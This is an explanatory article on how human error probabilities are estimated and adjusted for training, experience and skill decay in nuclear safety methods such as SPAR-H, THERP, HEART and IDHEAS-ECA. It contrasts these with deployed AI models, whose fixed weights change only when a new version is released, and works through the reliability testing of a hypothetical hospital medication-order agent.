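# Training, experience and version updates: how error rates change for human operators and deployed AI models

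## Error rates, human operators and model versions

An error rate is the share of attempts at a task that a person or machine gets wrong. Nuclear power and other industries where one mistake can kill have estimated error rates for their staff for decades. Organisations that give work to artificial intelligence (AI) now need them for software too. People's error rates fall gradually with practice and rise gradually without it. In most current uses, an AI model learns nothing lasting from its work. It stays the same until its developer releases a new version, and then every copy that moves to the new version changes at once.

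### Human error in a risk model

Human reliability analysis is the branch of safety engineering that estimates how often people will fail at safety-critical tasks. In its glossary, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes it as a structured search for possible human failures, followed by an estimate of each failure's probability. The estimate can be based on data, models or expert judgment. Here, an operator is anyone who runs or supervises a safety-relevant process, such as one in a reactor or a hospital.

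The central quantity is the human error probability (HEP), the estimated chance that a person fails at a defined task in a defined situation. Closing a valve on a quiet afternoon therefore has a different HEP from closing the same valve at night with a dozen alarms sounding.

Analysts adjust an HEP to a particular situation using performance shaping factors (PSFs), which are conditions, such as stress or training, that raise or lower it. Blackman, Gertman and Boring (2008), in *Human Error Quantification Using Performance Shaping Factors in the SPAR-H Method*, describe a simple version for nuclear plants. The analyst first decides whether the task is mainly diagnosis (working out what is wrong), which starts from an error probability of 0.01, or mainly action (carrying out a known step), which starts from 0.001. The analyst then applies a multiplier for each of eight factors: available time,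 stress, complexity, experience and training, procedures, equipment design, fitness for duty and the way the plant organises its work. For example, high stress doubles the probability and a poorly written procedure multiplies it by five, so a diagnosis under both has an error probability of 0.01 × 2 × 5 = 0.1. The base rates and multipliers come largely from an older handbook of expert and field estimates, and Blackman and colleagues concede that the method does not guarantee valid HEPs.

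An HEP is an input to a probabilistic risk assessment, which traces possible accidents as chains of events. Each chain starts with an initiating event, such as a loss of cooling, and runs through the equipment and people that could still stop the accident. A human failure is an event in the chain with a probability, just as a pump or valve failure is. It may be an omission (nobody opens the valve) or a wrong act (somebody opens the wrong one). According to NRC training slides, analysts first identify the errors, then model them within the overall risk, and then quantify them.

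Suppose, using invented figures, that a plant loses cooling once in ten years, that the automatic backup fails to start on 1 occasion in 100, and that the operator then fails to start it by hand, also on 1 occasion in 100 (an HEP of 0.01). If these failures are unrelated, the whole chain happens 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00001 times a year, or once in 100,000 years. With an HEP of 0.1, it happens once in 10,000 years. If an HEP was right when the analyst recorded it but is now wrong by a factor of ten, the estimate for this chain is wrong by the same factor. Regulators act on such estimates. For example, NRC staff use risk assessments when they review proposed changes to a plant's licence. *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)* (Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra, 2022) describes a newer method that NRC staff have since developed for the human part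 of these assessments.

### Weights, versions and names

The AI models that now read documents, write code and answer questions are networks of simple connected units. Each connection has a strength, recorded as a number called a weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) explains that during training, a program feeds the network an enormous number of examples and, when the output is wrong, adjusts the weights to make the next output a little better. Once training ends, the weights determine how the model responds to a given input.

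Using the model, which engineers call inference, is a separate process from training. The computer combines the input with the weights in a long series of multiplications and additions to produce an output. This calculation reads the weights but does not change them. During ordinary use, no program measures the error and corrects the weights unless somebody has built the system to do so. Suppose a pharmacist tells a model that it has misread an abbreviation. The correction can help for the rest of that exchange because it is now part of the text the model receives. It has no effect on a later exchange unless another program has stored it and adds it to the input.

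That other program belongs to the surrounding software, which is everything other than the weights that shapes the model's behaviour: instructions, tools, memory, document retrieval, sampling settings and the code that serves the model to users. Bengio and colleagues make the same division when they call GPT-5 a model and ChatGPT a system, since ChatGPT combines several models with a chat window, web access and other components. A language model calculates probabilities for the possible next pieces of text, and the software then picks one, often partly by chance. Fixed weights therefore fix the odds of each answer, but an unchanged model can still answer a question correctly one day and get it wrong the next.

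A model version is one fixed set of weights released under a name or date. The provider is the company that trains the model and usually also serves it. The deployer is the organisation that uses the model in its own product or process, commonly by sending each request to the provider over the internet with the name of the model it wants. Some names always refer to the same weights, while others are aliases that the provider can switch to a new version.

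A model name can refer to a fixed version or be an alias that the provider moves to newer versions, and the two kinds of name may differ by only a few digits. According to Anthropic's *Models IDs and versioning*, claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929 is a single version, while claude-sonnet-4-5 points to the most recent dated version. In the September 2025 version of its *Models overview*, Anthropic wrote that it typically moved aliases within a week of a new release, and it recommended specific versions for production use. From the Claude 4.6 generation on, Anthropic has dropped the date from the names of fixed versions, so claude-sonnet-4-6 is a fixed version and not an alias. When OpenAI released three GPT-5.6 models in July 2026, it made gpt-5.6 an alias for one of them, gpt-5.6-sol, according to its *Changelog*. Because these conventions differ, a deployer has to look up what a name means with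 each provider.

Providers offer fixed versions because a model that is better overall can be worse at a particular job. OpenAI gave this reason in 2023, according to a passage quoted by a user in the forum thread *Realtime floating tag does not point to the newest model*. It said that most of its measures had improved but performance on some tasks might fall, so customers could stay with the version they had. Even when a customer uses a fixed version, the provider can still change the surrounding software on its side.

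### The medication-order agent

A hypothetical hospital uses an AI agent to check medication orders. An agent is a model with software that lets it use tools and carry out a task in several steps. When a doctor enters an order, the agent reads the order and the patient's record, looks up the drug, and either passes the order or flags it for a pharmacist. The supervising pharmacist is the operator. The hospital is the deployer and has chosen a fixed model version.

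Before relying on the agent, the hospital ran it on 10,000 orders picked at random from its own files, and pharmacists checked the results. They found 200 errors, a rate of 2%. Most were nuisances, such as a flag on a harmless order. The 200 errors are enough for a fairly precise estimate, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.7% to 2.3%.

The hospital worries more about critical errors, which could kill or seriously injure a patient, such as approving a tenfold overdose. To look for these, it ran a second test on 4,600 orders from the same mix and reviewed each result more closely. The agent made no critical errors, but it could still make one in the future, so the hospital needs a way to calculate an upper limit on the critical error rate from a test that found none.

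Engineers faced this problem earlier with software that shuts down nuclear reactors, and the terms used here come from their work. A demand is an occasion when the system must act correctly. For a reactor's protection system, it is a set of sensor readings that requires a shutdown, and for the agent it is one medication order. The probability of failure on demand (pfd) is the chance that the system fails on a randomly chosen demand. This measure suits systems that act when called on. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that a rate of failures over time is a better fit for software that controls a process continuously. In a risk model, a pfd for critical errors can replace the HEP that would be used if a person did the checking.

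Call the agent's pfd for critical errors p. The chance that it gets through one order without a critical error is 1 − p. If the orders are independent of one another, the chance that it gets through n of them is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times:

P(no failure in n demands) = (1 − p)^n

Now suppose that p were exactly 1 in 1,000. The chance of 4,600 clean orders would be 0.999^4600, which is about 0.010, or 1%. If p were larger, the chance would be smaller still. So either the true rate is below about 1 in 1,000, or the hospital has seen a piece of luck that comes up at most about once in a hundred such tests. This is what it means to have 99% confidence in a critical-error rate of at most 1 in 1,000. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, give the exact requirement as 4,603 clean demands, so 4,600 is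 a hair short. The same formula gives the chance of a clean test for other true rates:

| True critical-error rate | Chance of no critical error in 4,600 orders |
|---|---|
| 1 in 500 | 0.01% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 10% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% |

The test is good at ruling out an agent that fails once in 500 orders, but it can hardly distinguish an agent that fails once in 10,000 from one that never fails.

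The same formula gives an upper limit on the error rate p after n cases with no failures. The hospital chooses α, the chance of being misled that it will accept, which is 0.05 for 95% confidence and 0.01 for 99%. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to α and taking logarithms gives a limit of about ln(1/α)/n, because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. Since ln 20 is almost exactly 3, the limit is about 3/n at 95% confidence. At 99% it is about 4.6/n. A run of 3,000 orders without a failure thus supports a rate of 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence, and the hospital's 4,600 orders support about 1 in 1,500 at that level. Littlewood and Wright calculate that a test with one failure needs 6,636 demands to support 1 in 1,000 at 99%, compared with about 4,600 for a test with none.

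Such a result gives 99% confidence that the error rate is 1 in 1,000 or better, but it doesn't limit how bad the rate could be in the remaining 1% of cases. Littlewood and Wright therefore call it dangerously misleading to treat the rate as though it simply were 1 in 1,000 or better. The result also doesn't show how long the agent will go on without a critical error, which matters most to the hospital. Littlewood and Strigini showed that an observer who starts with no opinion and sees a clean period of running time should give even odds that a further period of the same length will be clean. The result is nearly the same when counting orders instead of hours. If the hospital handles 4,600 orders in a fortnight, its clean test justifies only about even odds of a fortnight without a critical error. To justify better odds, the hospital needs a longer test or other good reasons to trust the agent.

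### What the estimate assumes

These calculations depend on conditions that the formula doesn't include. *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) lists the conditions that the international safety standard IEC 61508 sets for tests of this kind. One is that somebody can tell when a failure has happened. This is fairly easy for a reactor, since every simulated emergency should end in a shutdown, but for the agent it depends on pharmacists who might themselves miss a dangerous interaction.

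The standard also requires that the test runs be independent. Critical errors may instead cluster, for example because the agent misreads one unusual order form every time it appears. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, model an extreme case in which each result repeats the one before. The chance of a clean test is then 1 − p however long the test is, so 4,600 clean orders provide no more evidence than one. Real tests are unlikely to be that dependent, but 4,600 orders that include many near-copies still provide less evidence than 4,600 independent ones.

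In a working hospital, the condition most likely to fail is that the test matches the operational profile, which is the mix of demands a system meets in use. Suppose that 1% of the test orders, 46 of them, were for children, and that the hospital then opens a children's ward and the share rises to 10%. The test does not guarantee that any critical errors are spread evenly, and in the worst case all of them fall on children's orders. Those orders are now ten times as common, so by the formula of Bishop and Povyakalo the limit also rises tenfold, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, even though neither the agent nor the test results have changed. Littlewood and Strigini argue that a product's reliability is always specific to its environment, and note that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another.

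The last condition is that the system in use is the same one that was tested. For this reason, when a test reveals a fault, reactor engineers correct the software and restart the count from zero. A human operator never meets the condition exactly, because someone who passed an assessment in January will have practiced or forgotten things by June. A fixed model version meets it well as far as the weights go. If the hospital had used an alias instead, the provider could have put a new model behind the same name overnight, and the 10,000 marked orders and the 4,600 clean ones would describe a version no longer in use.

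The hospital has an error rate of 2% and a critical-error rate of at most 1 in 1,000, both for one version and one mix of orders. When do these rates stop being accurate, and what must the hospital retest after a change?

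## How human reliability methods credit training and experience

Analysts expect a human operator's error rate to depend on practice, so they raise the estimate for a beginner and lower it for an expert. Methods differ in how large these adjustments are and whether they depend on other conditions, such as stress. SPAR-H, the US nuclear method with eight multipliers, uses the simplest approach.

### Three levels in SPAR-H

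In SPAR-H, an operator with less than about six months of relevant experience or training is at the low level. Anyone with more is at the nominal level, except "a demonstrated master" with extensive experience, who is at the high level. In the method's 2005 manual, NUREG/CR-6883, the low level multiplies the error probability by 10 for diagnosis and by 3 for action. The nominal level leaves both probabilities unchanged, and the high level halves them.

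Consider the operator who has to start a reactor's backup cooling by hand. The operator must first work out that the automatic start has failed, which is diagnosis, and then start the system, which is action. Whaley, Kelly and colleagues (2012), in *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance*, recommend counting both parts unless the analyst has a strong reason to leave one out, because people rarely act without some thought. The analyst adds the two probabilities. With every other factor at its nominal level, the results are:

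| Operator | Diagnosis | Action | Whole task |
|---|---|---|---|
| New (low) | 0.01 × 10 = 0.1 | 0.001 × 3 = 0.003 | 0.103 |
| Ordinary (nominal) | 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 | 0.001 × 1 = 0.001 | 0.011 |
| Expert (high) | 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 | 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.0005 | 0.0055 |

In the hypothetical plant that loses cooling once every ten years, the whole chain of failures happens about once in 9,700 years with a new operator, once in 91,000 years with an ordinary one and once in 182,000 years with an expert. Most of the credit therefore comes from the step from new to ordinary operator, and the further practice needed to become an expert only halves the estimated frequency.

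Multiplication breaks down when several things go wrong together. A new operator's factor of 10 would raise the earlier 0.1, for a diagnosis under high stress with a poor procedure, to 1.0, or certain failure. When three or more factors are adverse, the SPAR-H analyst therefore uses a correction, in which N is the base value and C is the product of all the multipliers:

HEP = (N × C) / (N × (C − 1) + 1)

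Here N is 0.01 and C is 2 × 5 × 10 = 100, so the HEP is 1/1.99, or about 0.5. The new operator is now five times as likely to fail as the ordinary one, instead of ten times.

### What the analyst weighs

When choosing a level, Whaley and colleagues tell the analyst to consider how many years the operator or crew has worked, how long ago they trained on this type of accident, how often they repeat the training and which systems the task involves. The analyst also considers whether they have met a similar scenario at work or in training.

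The quality of the training can matter as much as the amount. According to Whaley and colleagues, an analyst might choose the low level if the training left out the situation, if the crew rehearses it too rarely to keep the skill fresh, or if the simulator does not respond as the real plant does. For example, an operator who has practised on a simulator where pressure falls slowly may wait too long to act in a plant where it falls fast.

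For these reasons, six months is not a firm rule. Whaley and colleagues note that five months of thorough training in an activity may leave an operator better qualified than many years of infrequent training. They also have the analyst judge experience and training together, so strength in one can make up for weakness in the other. An analyst could reasonably rate a recently hired operator who has practiced a rare accident many times at the nominal level for that accident, and a colleague with ten years of uneventful service at the low level.

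*The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers* (Boring and Blackman, 2007) lists the separate multipliers that the first version of the method, from 1995, used for combinations of training and experience. For an operator with little experience, the multiplier was 10 with poor training and 1 with good training. For an operator with long experience, it was 5 with poor training and 0.5 with good training. Good training therefore removed the whole penalty for inexperience, while long experience only halved the penalty for poor training. The current three levels no longer show this difference, so the analyst has to account for it by judgment.

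If the analyst has too little information to judge an operator's training and experience, the rule is to use the nominal multiplier of 1. The operator then gets the same error estimate as an ordinary one, which is too low if the operator is new.

Laumann and Rasmussen (2014), in *Suggestions for improvements to the definitions of SPAR-H performance shaping factors*, object to defining the levels by time in the job. They cite a meta-analysis of work experience and job performance by Quinones, Ford and Teachout, in which length of service was among the weakest predictors of performance. The amount of work a person had done was a better predictor, with an average correlation of 0.43, as was experience with the particular task, at 0.41. Laumann and Rasmussen propose that the analyst count how many times, or how often, the operators have performed or practised the task. This seems a clear improvement,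 although a correlation of 0.43 means that experience accounts for only about 18% of the variation in performance. The studies also measured general job performance, not the chance of a dangerous error.

Experience affects other SPAR-H factors too. The complexity factor includes a level for an obvious diagnosis, which cuts the error probability to a tenth, and Whaley and colleagues allow it only for situations the operators have met before, at least in training. They also reserve high stress for situations outside the operators' experience or training. When a crew faces something new, an analyst could therefore penalize the same gap in training three times, under experience, stress and complexity. Whaley and colleagues warn against such double counting, but the analyst has to notice it.

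### The same factor in other methods

Many of SPAR-H's numbers come from the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), described in Swain and Guttmann's *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (draft 1980, final edition 1983). In THERP, experience changes the effect of stress. The analyst multiplies the base error probability by a factor that depends on the level of stress and on whether the operator is skilled or a novice. Boring and Blackman report that for action tasks the two groups do not differ at very low stress, but at the upper end of the range the multiplier is 5 for a skilled operator and 10 for a novice. A base error probability of 0.001 would then rise to 0.005 for the skilled operator and 0.01 for the novice.

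In SPAR-H, by contrast, a new operator is three times as likely as an ordinary one to get an action wrong, whether the control room is calm or in an emergency. THERP's pattern is easier to believe, since a novice with plenty of time and a clear procedure can often do what an expert does. But its numbers for severe stress are based on little data, because experiments that truly frighten people are hard to run and to justify ethically. Swain and Guttmann acknowledged this shortage themselves, according to Boring and Blackman.

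The Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART), which the British engineer Jeremy Williams developed in the 1980s, has separate multipliers for a new person and a new situation. The analyst picks a general type of task, which has its own base value, and then applies multipliers for conditions that make errors more likely. Operator inexperience multiplies the probability by up to 3. Unfamiliarity with an important situation that is rare or new multiplies it by up to 17. The analyst also judges what share of the full effect applies, using this formula:

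Multiplier used = (full multiplier − 1) × share + 1

At a share of one half, inexperience doubles the error probability and unfamiliarity multiplies it by nine.

Laumann and Rasmussen argue that SPAR-H's largest training multiplier, 10, is very low compared with HEART's figure for a condition with similar content. They propose a multiplier of 50 when operators have no training on the task, and treating failure as certain when the training does not match the task, though they describe their suggestions as work in progress. SPAR-H's 10 is low compared with HEART's multiplier for unfamiliarity, but it looks high compared with HEART's multiplier for inexperience. The two methods divide the problem differently, so comparing their figures cannot show whether either is right.

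IDHEAS-ECA, the newer method from NRC staff, also separates the person from the situation. Xing and colleagues divide a task into detecting, understanding, deciding, acting and coordinating between teams, and the analyst estimates the chance of failing at each. The base probability depends partly on how familiar the scenario is. In the NRC's 2022 tables, the base probability of failing to understand a situation is 0.001 for a routine task with no other difficulties, 0.01 for a scenario that operators have trained on but seldom perform, 0.1 for an unfamiliar one and 0.3 for an extremely rare event such as the Fukushima accident.

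The method then multiplies the base probability by a factor for training. The multiplier for an inexperienced operator is 3 for detecting, understanding, deciding and acting. This matches HEART's figure but only weakly confirms it, because the NRC's entry also repeats HEART's example of a newly qualified tradesman and probably took the number from HEART too. Because skill fades between training sessions, the tables also include multipliers for the time between them: 1 for less than six months, 1.2 for six to twelve months, and 5 or 10, depending on the function, for more than four years.

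Some of the largest multipliers are for specific gaps in training. If operators have not learned how urgent a key alarm is, they are 20 times as likely to fail to detect the problem. If poor training on how systems fail leads them to stop gathering evidence too early, they are 15 times as likely to misunderstand the situation. A lack of hands-on practice multiplies the chance of error by only 1.5. Two operators with the same years of service can therefore have very different estimated error rates, depending on what their training left out.

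The following table compares the four methods:

| Method | Effect of inexperience | Related adjustments |
|---|---|---|
| SPAR-H | × 10 for diagnosis, × 3 for action | × 0.5 for an expert |
| THERP | None at very low stress, up to double a skilled operator's rate at high stress | Part of the stress multiplier |
| HEART | Up to × 3 | Up to × 17 for an unfamiliar situation |
| IDHEAS-ECA | × 3 | Up to × 10 for infrequent training, up to × 20 for specific gaps |

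Suppose an ordinary operator has a 0.01 chance of misdiagnosing the cooling failure. For a new operator, SPAR-H's multiplier raises this to 0.1 and IDHEAS-ECA's raises it to 0.03. IDHEAS-ECA would give 0.1 for an experienced operator whose training sessions were more than four years apart.

### Where the multipliers came from

SPAR-H's error rate of 0.01 for diagnosis is THERP's estimate of how often control-room staff fail to diagnose an abnormal event within 30 minutes. Its rate of 0.001 for action matches the rates in THERP and an older reactor study for several simple slips, such as operating a switch by mistake.

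The training multipliers have a weaker basis. In 1995 SPAR-H's developers took the multiplier of 10 for an inexperienced and poorly trained operator from THERP's stress table, where it applies to a novice under heavy stress. SPAR-H applies the same 10 to a diagnosis even without stress, and an analyst who also finds extreme stress multiplies by a further 5. Boring and Blackman compared SPAR-H's 2005 multipliers with the closest THERP entries. For low experience, THERP's multiplier is 2 for both diagnosis and action, while SPAR-H's are 10 for diagnosis and 3 for action. The developers originally used 10 for both but later cut the multiplier for action, in a revision where experts softened values that seemed too cautious and strengthened others that seemed too weak.

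The expert's multiplier of 0.5 has a similar history. The 1995 version linked it to a note that, in THERP, skilled workers make half as many errors as novices. But SPAR-H halves an expert's error probability compared with an ordinary operator's, not a novice's. Boring and Blackman also list no THERP value for this multiplier in their comparison for 2005. All three numbers used to distinguish operators by training (10, 3 and 0.5) therefore depend heavily on expert judgment.

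THERP's numbers are also weakly supported. Yang, Park and colleagues (2023), in *An Experimental Investigation of Students' Learning Effects*, note that its data date from the 1980s and came from outside the nuclear industry. Boring and Blackman concede that the factors may not multiply or act independently, and call for more experiments to test this. The order of the three levels is much safer to rely on than the size of the differences between them. An analyst can reasonably assume that a new operator makes more errors than an ordinary one, but should check how many more against the plant's own history.

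The IDHEAS-ECA values draw more on data, since NRC staff based most of them on published studies of human error, but some are placeholders. The NRC uses 1.1 where it found only qualitative evidence that a condition harms performance, and 1.2 where experiments showed harm but the results could not be turned into error rates. The 1.2 for training every six to twelve months matches the second placeholder, so readers can't assume it is a measured increase of 20%.

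### What simulator data add

Yang and colleagues measured how quickly beginners catch up. They had 16 nuclear engineering students in South Korea run a simplified reactor simulator in four sessions about two weeks apart, with four scenarios in each. They compared the students with professional operators from an earlier experiment:

| Group | Errors per task | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|
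| Students, session 1 | 2.36% | 9.2 seconds |
| Students, session 2 | 1.25% | 8.2 seconds |
| Students, session 3 | 0.75% | 7.8 seconds |
| Students, session 4 | 0.67% | 6.5 seconds |
| Professional operators | 0.59% | 4.8 seconds |

In the first session the students made four times as many errors as the operators. From the second session on, the difference in errors was no longer statistically significant, though with only 16 students a moderate difference could easily go undetected. The students were slower throughout, which matters in an accident where time is short.

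The results of Yang and colleagues' experiment bear on SPAR-H's multipliers, although they did not design it to test them. The students worked through procedures step by step, which is closer to action than to diagnosis. For action, SPAR-H predicts a factor of three if the professionals count as ordinary operators and six if they count as experts, compared with the observed factor of four. The results fit the six-month threshold less well, since most of the gap closed within a few sessions. However, the students may mainly have been learning how to use a simple simulator, and a full control room would take much longer to master. The experiment also has little bearing on the multiplier of 10 for diagnosis, which affects the estimates most.

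The students also rated their own awareness of the situation higher than the professionals did, and Yang and colleagues suspect overconfidence. An analyst who relied on operators' opinions of their readiness could therefore assign beginners too high a level.

Given the difference in speed, a shortage of time might hurt a beginner more than an expert. SPAR-H multiplies the error probability by 10 for anyone who has barely enough time. *Experience-Performance Impact Curve (EPIC)* (Gideon and Boring, 2024) argues that experience significantly changes how time pressure affects decisions, and that traditional methods often neglect this. It proposes a conceptual approach in which experience alters the effect of other factors. For example, using invented numbers, the multiplier for a rushed diagnosis might be 15 for a new operator and 4 for an expert. An expert's error probability would then be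 0.01 × 0.5 × 4 = 0.02, compared with 0.05 in SPAR-H. This would restore, for time pressure, the kind of interaction with experience that THERP included for stress and SPAR-H's developers dropped for simplicity.

### Learning and differences between people

All of these methods assume that doing a task changes the person who does it. Months of service can serve as a rough measure of skill because an operator usually remembers something from each shift. The hospital's medication-order agent retains nothing from its earlier work because its weights are fixed. If an analyst moved the agent from the low level to the nominal level after six months in service, its estimated error probability for diagnosis would fall by a factor of ten even though the agent had not changed.

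The methods also assume that operators differ. Whaley and colleagues note that analysts cannot predict which individual will face an accident, so they have the analyst estimate how long an average operator would need for a diagnosis. Individual operators can differ widely from that average. Suppose a plant has ten operators who work equally often: one new, eight ordinary and one expert. With SPAR-H's multipliers, their average error probability for diagnosis is 0.0185, and the new operator accounts for more than half of the expected errors. The plant can pair that person with the expert or assign them simpler work for a while. Once the new operator reaches the ordinary level, the average falls to 0.0095.

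A hospital that runs ten copies of the same model version has no such spread to manage. It has no senior copy to check a junior copy's work, and if one copy is likely to misread an order, the other nine are just as likely to misread it.

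## How operator skill fades and how it is kept current

An analyst who rates an operator at SPAR-H's ordinary level is describing that operator at one point in time. Skill builds during training, fades without use, and returns with a refresher. Nuclear and aviation regulators therefore set deadlines for practice and testing.

### Learning and forgetting curves

A learning curve plots errors against practice. It usually falls steeply at first and then flattens. Wijlens, Zaal and Pool (2020), in *Retention of Manual Control Skills in Multi-Axis Tracking Tasks*, use a common formula:

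error after i practice runs = a + (1 − F)^i × (b − a)

Here b is the starting error and a is the error level at which more practice stops helping. F is the learning rate, the share of the remaining gap that each run closes.

A forgetting curve plots errors after practice stops. In a simple version, errors rise quickly at first and then more slowly, towards the level of an untrained person:

error after t months = u − (u − s) × e^(−t/D)

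Here u is the untrained error, s is the error when practice stopped, and D is the skill's durability in months. After D months the person has lost about 63% of what training gained. This is only one possible forgetting curve, and Wijlens and colleagues note that many researchers doubt that a single curve fits every skill.

Suppose, using invented figures, that an operator is learning to diagnose a cooling failure. The error probability starts at 0.1 and can fall no lower than 0.01. Each of six training sessions closes half of the remaining gap, and D is 24 months. A year later the operator has a refresher of two sessions. Relearning is faster, so each session closes three quarters of the remaining gap, and D then doubles to 48 months.

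| Time | Error probability |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.100 |
| After two sessions | 0.033 |
| After six sessions | 0.011 |
| Six months without practice | 0.031 |
| Twelve months without practice | 0.046 |
| After the refresher | 0.012 |
| Twelve months after the refresher | 0.032 |

The measured error rate depends heavily on when the operator is tested. A test straight after training gives 0.011, but the average over the following year is 0.030, nearly three times as high, and the rate reaches 0.046 just before the refresher. In the hypothetical plant that loses cooling once every ten years, the whole chain of failures would happen about once in 88,000 years at a rate of 0.011, and about once in 22,000 years at 0.046.

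### An experiment on flying skills

Wijlens and colleagues measured both curves in 38 people new to the task, nearly all of them students. Each participant used a sidestick to keep a simulated airliner's roll and pitch close to a constantly moving target, and did 100 runs of 90 seconds over four days. In the group that later returned only once, the fitted pitch error fell from 5.75 degrees towards 1.25, with each run closing about 6% of the remaining gap, so the gap halved about every ten runs.

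The participants then stopped practising. Thirteen came back for retesting after six months, another thirteen after three and six months, and the remaining twelve after two, four and six months. The early retests had only five runs each, to limit relearning, and the six-month retest had 25.

At each group's first retest, the average error was 0.19 degrees higher in pitch and 0.58 degrees higher in roll than at the end of training, increases of roughly 15% and 33%. Participants had therefore kept most of their skill. Pitch control had levelled off earlier in training, so they had practised it for longer after they stopped improving. Psychologists call this overlearning, and earlier studies had found that it slows forgetting.

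People who had waited two months had lost about as much skill as people who had waited six. Wijlens and colleagues infer that skill drops quickly in the first months and then more slowly. They had predicted the opposite, because people in two earlier flying experiments lost skill slowly at first and faster later. The new result is suggestive at best, because a moderate difference between two and six months could easily go undetected with 12 or 13 people in a group, and the experiment has no measurements from the first two months, when most of the loss would have happened.

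The results on refreshers are also mixed. Five runs were enough to bring tracking errors back to about the end-of-training level after two months, but not after three. At six months, only the group with two earlier retests showed no significant loss, but the group with one earlier retest did worse than the group with none, though not significantly. The experiment gives some support to frequent short practice but doesn't show which interval is best.

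Relearning was faster than learning in the two groups that had lost skill by the six-month test. In the group with no earlier retest, each relearning run closed about 23% of the gap in pitch. Individual results varied widely, however. One participant was still considerably worse than at the end of training after 25 runs of renewed practice, while two others ended slightly better.

These figures are tracking errors in degrees, so an analyst can't convert them directly into an HEP. They also come from novices, whom Wijlens and colleagues chose because they could not expect working pilots to stop flying for six months.

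### Which skills fade, and in whom

Reactor operators mostly need mental skills, such as working out what has gone wrong. In *Factors Influencing Attenuating Skill Decay in High-Risk Industries*, Klostermann, Conein and colleagues (2022) reviewed 58 studies of complex mental skills and found that the task, the training method and the person all affect how much skill people retain. A procedure with few steps seems easier to retain than the skill of monitoring a system and predicting what it will do. They also found that short refreshers work, but the best type (for example, hands-on practice, mental rehearsal or a test) depends on the task.

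Operators can lose a skill they rarely use, even if they work every day. Klostermann and colleagues point out that operators in a highly automated plant monitor and make small adjustments all the time, but may not need their emergency skills until years after training. The pharmacist who supervises the hospital's medication-order agent could have the same problem. If the pharmacist reviews only the orders that the agent flags, they get little practice at spotting dangerous orders that it fails to flag, though they might have to catch one.

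*Air Traffic Controller Competence Retention and Retention Modelling* (ten Hove, Tillema and Eaglestone, 2022) uses a model in which experience slows forgetting. The researchers tested five Dutch military controllers, including one student, on heavy traffic in a simulator. Each scenario ended with a landing-system failure, so the controller had to guide an aircraft down by radar, a procedure controllers seldom use. Those who fell below standard had to train until they met it, and all five returned two to four months later.

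The study found no clear decline between the two sessions, but it can't rule one out because it tested only five people, two of whom were still handling traffic at work. In the first session, an instructor rated as an expert needed full retraining while one rated as a novice needed none, although both had gone 18 months without heavy traffic. The expert was also about 30 years older, and two people are too few to show what caused the difference. Still, their results illustrate why an employer should test people instead of relying on their records.

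### Adding time to the error estimate

SPAR-H has no separate adjustment for the time since training, so the analyst has to allow for it when choosing a level for the experience and training factor. *A mathematical approach to using the forgetting curve* (*Annals of Nuclear Energy*, 2025) proposes calculating this factor from the number of training sessions and the time since training, using a forgetting curve fitted to experimental data. Two operators with six sessions each would get different estimates if one last trained a month ago and the other a year ago.

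This improves on three fixed levels, and analysts with the same training records would get the same answer. But the number and dates of sessions do not reflect how good the training was, and the Delft results suggest that people with identical training can forget at very different rates. A plant would also need to check the curve against its own operators before relying on it.

*Dynamicizing SPAR-H* (Boring, Mortenson and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper on calculating the same factor automatically, points out that training affects speed as well as accuracy. The two need not improve together. In the South Korean student experiment, the time per task fell by 17% between the third and fourth sessions, while the error rate barely changed. A plant that judged refreshers by speed alone could overestimate how much they reduce errors.

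In *Learning Curves in Control Rooms*, Duffey and Saull make a much bolder claim. Their learning hypothesis holds that accumulated experience determines the human failure rate, and they say their equation "has been validated against the full spectrum of the world's outcome data". This is hard to accept as a rule for individual operators because accumulated experience never decreases, so the hypothesis, taken literally, cannot explain how a skill fades through disuse. Accident rates also fall when engineers install better equipment or rewrite procedures, so a falling rate alone does not show that operators have learned. The hypothesis may describe how an industry improves, but an analyst should not use it to assume that a veteran is still ready for a rare emergency.

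### Requalification of reactor operators

US rules for reactor operators combine minimum time on duty with repeated training and tests. The minimum appears in *Subpart F—Licenses* of the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), the government's continuously updated online text of federal rules. Under the August 2026 text, a power-reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts (56 or 60 hours) each calendar quarter to stay active, a little over a tenth of full-time work. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision, including a full tour of the plant, before resuming normal duties.

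Operators get no practice in emergencies during quiet shifts, so they must also complete a requalification programme. Each programme lasts at most 24 months, and the next must follow promptly. Operators have to pass a written examination and an annual operating test. The standard programme requires them to practise some events every year, such as loss of coolant or electrical power, and others every two years, such as a break in a main steam line. They can practise on a simulator. The NRC may instead approve a programme that a plant designs from a systematic analysis of the job.

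The standard programme also requires operators to know about changes to the plant's design and procedures. An operator who remembers everything from the last course can still make a mistake if engineers have since moved a valve or changed the order of the steps.

For future reactors licensed under the new Part 53 rules, the NRC has dropped the fixed number of shifts. Under eCFR's *§ 53.780 Training, examination, and proficiency program*, each plant designs its own programme for keeping operators proficient, and the NRC must approve it. Operators must take a requalification examination at least every 24 months, and anyone who fails must stop operating until they retrain and pass.

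The rules for existing reactors may change too. The NRC's *The Future of Operator Licensing* (2026) lists the operator-licence rules among those under revision. Hale's *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the NRC proposed more flexibility in licensing control-room staff. The final rule is due on 31 March 2027, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026).

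### Recent experience and new equipment in aviation

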